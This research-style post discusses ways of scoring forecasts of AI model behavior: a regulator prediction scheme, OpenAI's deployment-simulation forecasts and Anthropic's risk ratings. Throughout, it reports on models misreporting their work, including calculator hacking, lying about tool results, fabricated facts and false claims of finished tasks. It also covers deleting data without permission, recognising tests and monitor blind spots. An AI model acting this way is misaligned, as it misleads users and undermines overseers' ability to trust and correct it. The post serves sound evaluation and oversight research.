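In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a risky model and submits its evaluation results. The regulator builds a second set of tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. It describes these tests in detail to the developer, whose staff work under supervision so that they can't run the tests themselves. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing,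 require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chance is a poor baseline when most outcomes are the same. If a model fails 95% of the tests, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better baseline, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Asking for probabilities would help too, because yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a hunch from near certainty.

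Chan was unsure whether the exercise would be worth the trouble. A developer worried that its tests don't generalize could just run more tests, without predicting anything. It might also be that nobody can predict test results well, which would be useful to learn once but would leave little reason to keep examining individual developers. He also didn't know how much information about the tests to withhold. The exercise becomes trivial if developers know too much, and even people who understand their model will fail if they know too little.

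A more serious weakness is that success in predicting further test results doesn't imply success in predicting behavior after release, since the second set of tests may have the same blind spots as the first. Chan argues only that a developer who can't predict those results probably can't predict behavior after release either, which seems right. It's also unclear whether skill in predicting ordinary behavior would extend to a model that deliberately behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm. Recording predictions about production traffic, as OpenAI later did, avoids the tests' blind spots but doesn't resolve this uncertainty about deceptive models.

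Chan also observed that underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities, or overestimating its safety, usually does more harm than the opposite error, because the developer may then release something that harms many people. A regulator could penalize underestimates of dangerous capabilities more heavily, but he warned that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

Suppose the regulator uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by w whenever the harmful event happens. A developer who believes the probability is q then gets the best expected score by reporting wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 5, a developer who believes the probability is 10% should report about 36%. The rule is no longer proper because it rewards overstating the risk, and the regulator can't tell whether a developer who reports 36% is really alarmed or protecting itself.

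Chan suggested also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate. A simpler remedy is to score forecasts with a proper scoring rule and apply caution when deciding whether to release. If a harmful release would be 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should delay whenever the honest probability of harm exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A more cautious developer can lower that threshold without inflating the forecast.

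*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a related forum proposal, would require developers to predict their model's outputs on fresh prompts within some tolerance, possibly at regular points during training before they could continue. This would test developers' understanding of the model in much finer detail, but a developer might predict a model's wording quite well and still miss the rare output that does damage.

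Several groups have since tried parts of the idea. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments. GPT-5 with web search predicted 79 newly reported results from 52 papers, with an average error of 14.1 points and a correlation of 0.78 with the true scores. It could evidently tell easy benchmarks from hard ones, but an error of 14 points would be larger than most of the differences that matter in an alignment audit.

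*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' self-descriptions, set out its expected results in advance. Before scoring any predictions on the test data, the researchers wrote down the direction and size they expected for each result, along with the text they would print if it failed. Nine of the thirteen results came out exactly as specified. The four misses are a useful warning, because the researchers had already seen results from the development data. Auditors could also write fallback text in advance, since a developer that has already drafted the sentence "our forecast was wrong" will find it harder to reinterpret the forecast later. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts are the closest to a full trial, because they concerned a released model's behavior in real conversations.

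### A one-page prediction log

A log for one release could fit on a page. The example below is for GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex at the default effort setting, and its numbers are again invented. Entries cover days 7 to 21 after release unless otherwise noted. Each entry would have a fuller version like the one for the obstacle finding.

| Prediction | Forecast | Baseline | Who settles it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
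| The share of unreported obstacles is at least 1.25 times GPT-6 Astra's | 0.45 | 0.30, from how often earlier releases showed such a rise | Outside reviewer, Brier score |
| In an outside evaluator's unseen security exercise, the model goes beyond its authorized target in fewer than 2% of 500 runs | 0.80 | 0.65, from people who know only the previous model's result | The evaluator, before release, Brier score |
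| Rate of attempts to get around a restriction | 8 per 100,000 tasks | 12 per 100,000, the previous model's rate | Outside reviewer, binomial log score |
| A kind of misbehavior absent from the system card appears at least ten times in 200,000 tasks | 0.10 | 0.15, from earlier releases | Two reviewers who must agree, Brier score |
| Within 90 days, OpenAI confirms that the model entered an outside organization's systems without permission | 0.02 | 0.05, from earlier releases | Anyone, from public statements, log score |

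In the first entry, the auditor bets that the finding from the two tests will partly carry over to Codex despite the added instructions. If the share rises as predicted, the auditor scores 0.30 and the baseline 0.49. If it doesn't, the auditor scores 0.20 and the baseline 0.09. The finding was useful for prediction only if predictions like this score better than the baseline on average over many releases.

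Only the security exercise can be scored early enough to affect the release, and it is close to what Chan proposed. Outsiders can score only the last entry without the developer's data. Like any count of incidents, that entry needs a note of how many transcripts the company searched.

Auditors who change their minds after release, when the first complaints come in, should add a new dated prediction and leave the old one in place. Both get a score, but only the first counts as a judgment made before release.

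## How well did OpenAI's pre-release forecasts match ChatGPT traffic?

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, OpenAI forecast how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, and later compared the forecasts with real conversations. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. But on the main test that OpenAI had registered in advance, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

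### How deployment simulation works

The forecasts came from deployment simulation, in which researchers replay past conversations with an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
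3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. Researchers add any important finds to their list of known misbehaviors, fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

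The simulation doesn't show how a conversation develops when the new model has been answering from the start. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, then to make it cheaper, then to check that the hotel was open. If the simulation samples the third message, GPT-5.4 receives everything up to that point, including GPT-5.2's two earlier answers, and writes the third answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

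The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, coding agents, software that other companies build on the models, and conversations with attached files.

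Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate, praise of extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. Eight cover misaligned behavior, such as hiding uncertainty or claiming to have finished a task. The last category counts how often the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses.

### What OpenAI registered, and when

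The researchers registered three hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans. The primary hypothesis was that the simulation would score better than a baseline forecast that the rate would be the same as the previous model's. The second was that the simulation would beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's tests built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses.

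OpenAI's team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, leaving the hypotheses, categories, measurement window and scoring rule unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcomes, though not made entirely before the release. Outsiders cannot verify the blinding because OpenAI held the data throughout.

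After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both favoring the simulation. A calculation error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. They corrected both and published the results for all three stages.

| Stage | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
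|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised April 20 | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The p-values are based on the average difference in log score, not the number of categories won. If the simulation had no real advantage, each category's difference would be equally likely to favor either side. The test therefore computes the average under every possible combination of signs and counts how many of these averages favor the simulation at least as much as the observed one. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them meet this condition, so p is 24/512, or 0.047.

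Williams and colleagues accept that the final results don't support their primary hypothesis. They also say the second result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

Another weakness of the second result is that Challenging Prompts were a poor basis for forecasting rates. To turn each test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category through just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. The published scores imply that assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have beaten the Challenging Prompts estimates by almost as much as the simulation did.

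### Why the simulation didn't beat "same rate as the last model"

"Lying about tools", which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, is a good example of how the log score worked here. The simulation forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 responses, GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0, and the observed rate was 206.8. Dividing the binomial log score by the number of responses gives these averages, where lower is better:

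- simulation: −[0.002068 × log 0.001982 + 0.997932 × log 0.998018] = 0.01485
- previous model's rate: −[0.002068 × log 0.00065 + 0.997932 × log 0.99935] = 0.01582

The difference is about 97 points per 100,000 responses in the simulation's favor. A perfect forecast would have scored only 0.2 points better than the simulation.

The simulation did worse than the baseline by almost exactly the same amount on "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. In the table, rates and score differences are per 100,000 responses, and a positive difference means the simulation did worse than the baseline.

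| Category | Observed | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| The other 15 categories together | | | | about +2 |
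| Total | | | | +64.6 |

The first two categories nearly cancel, so calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's deficit. The transcription error shows how easily one category could change the result. With the wrong baseline of 74 for fabricated facts, the simulation led by about 120 points in that category and about 156 overall, but with the correct baseline it trailed by 65 overall.

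The log score gives common behaviors most of the weight. The simulation predicted about a third of the observed rate of emotional reliance, and the baseline predicted about a third of the observed rate of lying about tools. Compared with a perfect forecast, the simulation lost 14 points for its error and the baseline lost 98, because lying about tools is more common. Few people would consider encouraging unhealthy dependence on a chatbot one-seventh as important as lying about tools. Williams and colleagues say they care more about the factor by which a forecast misses, but they used the log score because it suits statistical testing better.

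Judged by that factor, the simulation still did about as well as the baseline. For GPT-5.4, both had a median miss of around 1.5 times. The simulation missed by more than a factor of two in five categories and the baseline in seven. But all five of the simulation's large misses were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

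The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. On the GPT-5.4 figures alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used unchanged as the forecast.

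### Predicting large changes

The simulation looks better at predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. The other nine come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analyzed retrospectively.

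Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict an increase or a decrease. When the real change was less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine, little better than chance.

The simulation also came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Some of this advantage comes from selecting the categories that changed most, since a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly there, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

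A developer deciding on a release needs to know the reverse, which is whether a large change usually follows when the simulation predicts one. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. Eight categories are too few to support a strong conclusion, but five out of eight is a much worse result than 12 out of 13.

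One of the three failures suggests a partial remedy. The simulation forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses for the new model, well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, but the rate rose to 63.4. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, they got only 37.6, so the simulation was underestimating harassment by both models. Comparing the two simulated rates removes much of that shared bias and would have correctly indicated little change.

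### Calculator hacking

The simulation did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool and presents it as a web search. A user might then wrongly believe that the answer is based on sources. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behavior in the releases studied.

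The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast also got the direction wrong, implying a sharp drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate actually roughly tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any large gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this simulation with the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of starting from an older model's traffic.

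Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. A behavior involving a browser tool would plausibly be sensitive to such differences, but only a later forecast can show whether the fix worked.

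The age of the conversations used for forecasting caused smaller errors. For the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks, so changes in user requests may explain only part of the variation. Still, a forecast based on last week's conversations will probably be more accurate than one based on conversations several months old.

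### Looking for new kinds of misbehavior

The automated audit found no new kind of misaligned behavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as the third hypothesis predicted. The threshold of about 0.003% comes from the sample size. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 responses on average, and fewer than ten times in only one sample out of 200. Even with ten such behaviors, the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

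This calculation assumes that the audit detects every new behavior that occurs at least ten times, but there is little evidence for that. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these releases, so OpenAI could have caught it before launch. However, calculator hacking was relatively common, and finding it is weak evidence that the audit would detect ten scattered examples of something subtler. Planting a few rare behaviors in the data would be a better test.

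### Did the model recognize the simulation as a test?

Simulated deployment conversations are much harder for a model to recognize as tests than standard tests are. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

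The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for unprompted mentions of being in an alignment test. They found them in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 1.2% from tests for reward hacking, which is gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the simulation.

The advantage may be smaller for agents. Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' replies. It gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some network services.

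To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

In the later simulation for GPT-6 Astra, the simulated continuation won 42.6% of the time. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol across all 54,218 tasks (34 against 73), and 57% fewer when tasks where either model showed signs of evaluation awareness were excluded. The similar results are reassuring, but this check can't account for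 awareness that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning.

### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final responses for 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

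On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less. This is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader increased the average forecast error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the analysis with two older models added, and the error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, presumably because a grader can't tell that a model is hiding doubts without reading its chain of thought.

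WildChat did much worse on the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only about fourfold. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

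Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which responses were misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as overconfidence and poor judgment about when to refuse. The researchers don't know which is right.

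The judge may also have favored other OpenAI models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model barely changed the ranking. A judge from another company would be a better check. Nobody has compared WildChat estimates for the other companies' models with real traffic, because each company would have to do that with its own data.

### What the simulation can't forecast

Deployment simulation is a poor way to estimate very rare harms. OpenAI says these experiments couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Researchers could sample more of the riskiest conversations and then correct for the oversampling, but they would need to know which conversations are risky. Red-teaming and tests for particular dangers are still necessary.

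Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can run a user's email account, last month's chats will contain few situations in which it could send a damaging message. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are evidence that the method can handle the moderate changes between GPT-5-series models, all used for ordinary chat. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle a large jump in capability or the launch of a new kind of agent.

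Finally, the same grader labels the simulated and the real responses, so a forecast can match the observed rate even when both are wrong. Fabricated facts reduced the simulation's accuracy more than any other category, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal details from conversations may lead the grader for that category to flag innocent responses.

Graders can also underrate the severity of misbehavior that their instructions don't describe. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested the monitor it uses on coding agents by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3, the level at which humans mainly review transcripts.

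### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still publishes such forecasts, but it hasn't yet published a proper score for any made after GPT-5.4. The April 2026 GPT-5.5 card included estimates based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, such as harassment in about 0.056% of responses before any safeguards outside the model. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

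OpenAI didn't score those estimates in its next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. The card says that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real traffic, and that OpenAI will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

In its July card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of its April estimate for GPT-5.5. Yet in the same card it predicted no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment. To score old forecasts, OpenAI would need to save each version of its simulation and graders and rerun it after release.

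The July card did include a check on the simulation. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This check measures how realistic the simulation was, not whether OpenAI could predict a new model's behavior.

The July card's clearest predictions for ChatGPT were about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. Some of these may be noise, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories. If it tested about 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two such results. The simulation also contained no calculator hacking. After the miss on GPT-5.4, that result needs checking against real traffic before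 anyone treats the problem as solved.

One prediction in the July card has some support from real use. In simulations of its staff's coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company, but gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff using an early version of Sol, so OpenAI made the forecast after people had already seen the model at work.

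The alignment section of the September GPT-6 Astra card made forecasts only for coding traffic inside OpenAI, not for ChatGPT conversations, and it didn't score the July forecasts. OpenAI had also increased the number of misalignment categories from six to 11, which makes comparisons with earlier cards harder. The headline findings of the November GPT-6.2 card, as quoted in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new models with Astra but contain no forecast rates. It's unclear whether the rest of the card contains any.

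Anthropic's closest published figures are not forecasts that could be checked against later customer traffic. Its rate for Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers came from internal use it had already monitored, and it replayed the 2026 security incidents only after they had happened. Other developers may run such simulations privately, and Williams and colleagues urge them to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behavior.

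## Can a verdict such as "very low risk" be scored?

Williams and colleagues could score OpenAI's forecasts because each gave a number for something they could count. A risk report usually ends with a phrase such as "very low", which describes the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen. Anthropic has published a series of these verdicts, raised one and later corrected another, so its reports are useful for working out what a score would require.

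### From "very low" to "low"

The table shows Anthropic's main ratings of the risk that its models, acting against their developer's intentions, contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
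| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the detailed assessment |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's risk reports give their ratings in words, although the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy says the reports "quantify risk". The event being rated is also hard to verify. The February 2026 *Risk Report* gives priority to sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. Such an act could go unnoticed for years. Even someone who discovered it would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been beforehand, so there is no date on which anyone could establish whether the rating was right.

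The definition of the event also changed between reports. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes that a model makes when the stakes are high, but its April update on Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes". Anthropic at first blamed the Mythos 5 break-in largely on false information it had given the model. A case like this is relevant to the rating under the February definition whatever the model believed, but under the April definition its relevance depends on whether the mistake was honest.

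Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026, before it had finished its detailed study of the security incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited those incidents as the reason. Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

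This can be sound reasoning. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is right and 1 in 100 if the argument has a serious flaw. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall risk at

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

If an incident lowers that person's trust in the argument to 90%, the overall risk becomes

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900.

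The risk has risen more than fivefold, although every step of the argument still looks as good as before. The incidents showed that Anthropic's audits and monitoring could miss serious misbehavior, and the argument for "very low" relies on both. That is new evidence, although The Next Web describes the change as reflecting uncertainty instead.

It is less clear why this uncertainty changed the label when earlier doubts had not. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases, so the good record of earlier models counted for less. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It concluded that risk had risen but kept the label "very low". Perhaps the April increase was small and the August one large, but without numbers nobody outside the company can tell.

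The label was loose in other ways too. In February, Anthropic summarized the risks from all four threats it had studied as "low", although it had rated three of them "very low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out a similar problem in August. In one of its supporting claims, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in a model, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words had fixed meanings, the overall rating could not have been "very low", even before Anthropic allowed for extra uncertainty.

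Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, and the published review describes the decision about the change as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They may have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, or only about which word to use for the same likelihood. If each had written down a probability, they could have found out which it was.

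I think the August change was in the right direction, and that readers can learn little else from it. The ratings give a rough comparison between one report and the next, but they don't measure anything a later reader could check.

### The rating Anthropic corrected

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone produce a known type of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In August, it retroactively changed that rating to "low".

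The reason was a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with such weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with models and give feedback for training. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, which is partly why the gap lasted eleven months.

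Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

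This correction concerns safeguards rather than alignment. Anthropic had overlooked one of the ways people could reach the models, but the models did nothing unexpected. The case still shows why waiting for a catastrophe is a poor way to score a risk rating. No attack followed, so the February rating would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score even though one of its premises was false.

### Comparing Anthropic with METR

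METR has reviewed several of these verdicts, including some on "automated R&D". This is the risk that AI speeds up technical research enough to upset the balance of power or lead to AI systems causing catastrophic harm.

| Anthropic's verdict | METR's response |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2025: very low | Endorsed the level but doubted some of the arguments |
| Misalignment, February 2026: very low | Agreed, with more confidence because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents |
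| Automated R&D, February 2026: very low | Did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion |
| Automated R&D, August 2026: low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The third response, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, is the most critical. It raises significant problems with the rigor of Anthropic's argument and with Anthropic's interpretation of results. That doesn't mean the reviewers thought the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR also reviewed the August section on misalignment. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the August report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

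We could treat Anthropic and METR as forecasters and compare their judgment, but not by scoring their final verdicts, because both would score almost perfectly as long as no catastrophe happened.

Their disagreement over the early warning threshold, which concerns how far AI has automated AI research, is more useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also says it is less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models.

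They could have turned this disagreement into a forecast. Suppose they had agreed that a panel with access to Anthropic's records would decide within a year whether the July models had crossed the threshold, using the wording in force that month. If Anthropic gave a crossing 15% and METR gave it 45%, these would be the Brier scores:

| Panel's decision | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 0.7225 | 0.3025 |
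| Not crossed | 0.0225 | 0.2025 |

One such question proves little, but a few dozen would start to show who had the better judgment. The wording would need to stay the same even when Anthropic changes its thresholds, as it did for automated R&D between the February and August reports. METR would need to give a number too, since "plausible" is as vague as "low".

A fair comparison also requires forecasts made at the same time. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report after weeks of uneventful use, so it had evidence, whatever its value, that Anthropic lacked at release. The two assessments are also not independent. For that review, METR (2026) used its own measurements, some unreleased test results, and non-public material from Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues also made minor changes to METR's review of the August misalignment section after feedback from Anthropic, though they say their conclusions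 stayed the same. Each side should therefore record its probabilities before it sees the other's. METR already does something close to this when it publishes both the original and updated versions of a review, as it did in March and May 2026.

### What intelligence analysts learned

Intelligence agencies have struggled with vague verdicts for decades. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled a 1951 report that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official told Kent he had read this as odds well below even, but Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

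Kent proposed giving such words fixed numerical ranges. "Almost certain", for example, would mean 93%, give or take about six points. Many analysts resisted, but the US intelligence community eventually adopted a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
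| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to combine a probability and their confidence in it in the same sentence. Anthropic has been inconsistent about separating the two. In February it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it included its uncertainty about misalignment in the rating itself. Either approach can work, but readers need to know which one the company used before they compare two ratings.

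A verdict can be scored if it is given on a fixed scale. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence manager Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa. Analysts had made the forecasts over roughly six years and given each one a numerical probability. Coders later determined whether the predicted events had happened.

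The analysts did very well. Their Brier score was about 0.07, while always quoting the overall frequency would have scored about 0.24. Discrimination was about three-quarters of the highest possible value, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes were able to correct much of the underconfidence by shifting the probabilities toward 0 or 1.

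These results come from one division, which Barnes had led, and other offices may do worse. But they show that experts can attach numbers to difficult judgments in their ordinary work, and that an organization can learn something specific from scoring them. If risk assessors are also underconfident on the most important questions, Anthropic's cautious move to "low" might be an example, but nobody could tell from a handful of ratings without numbers.

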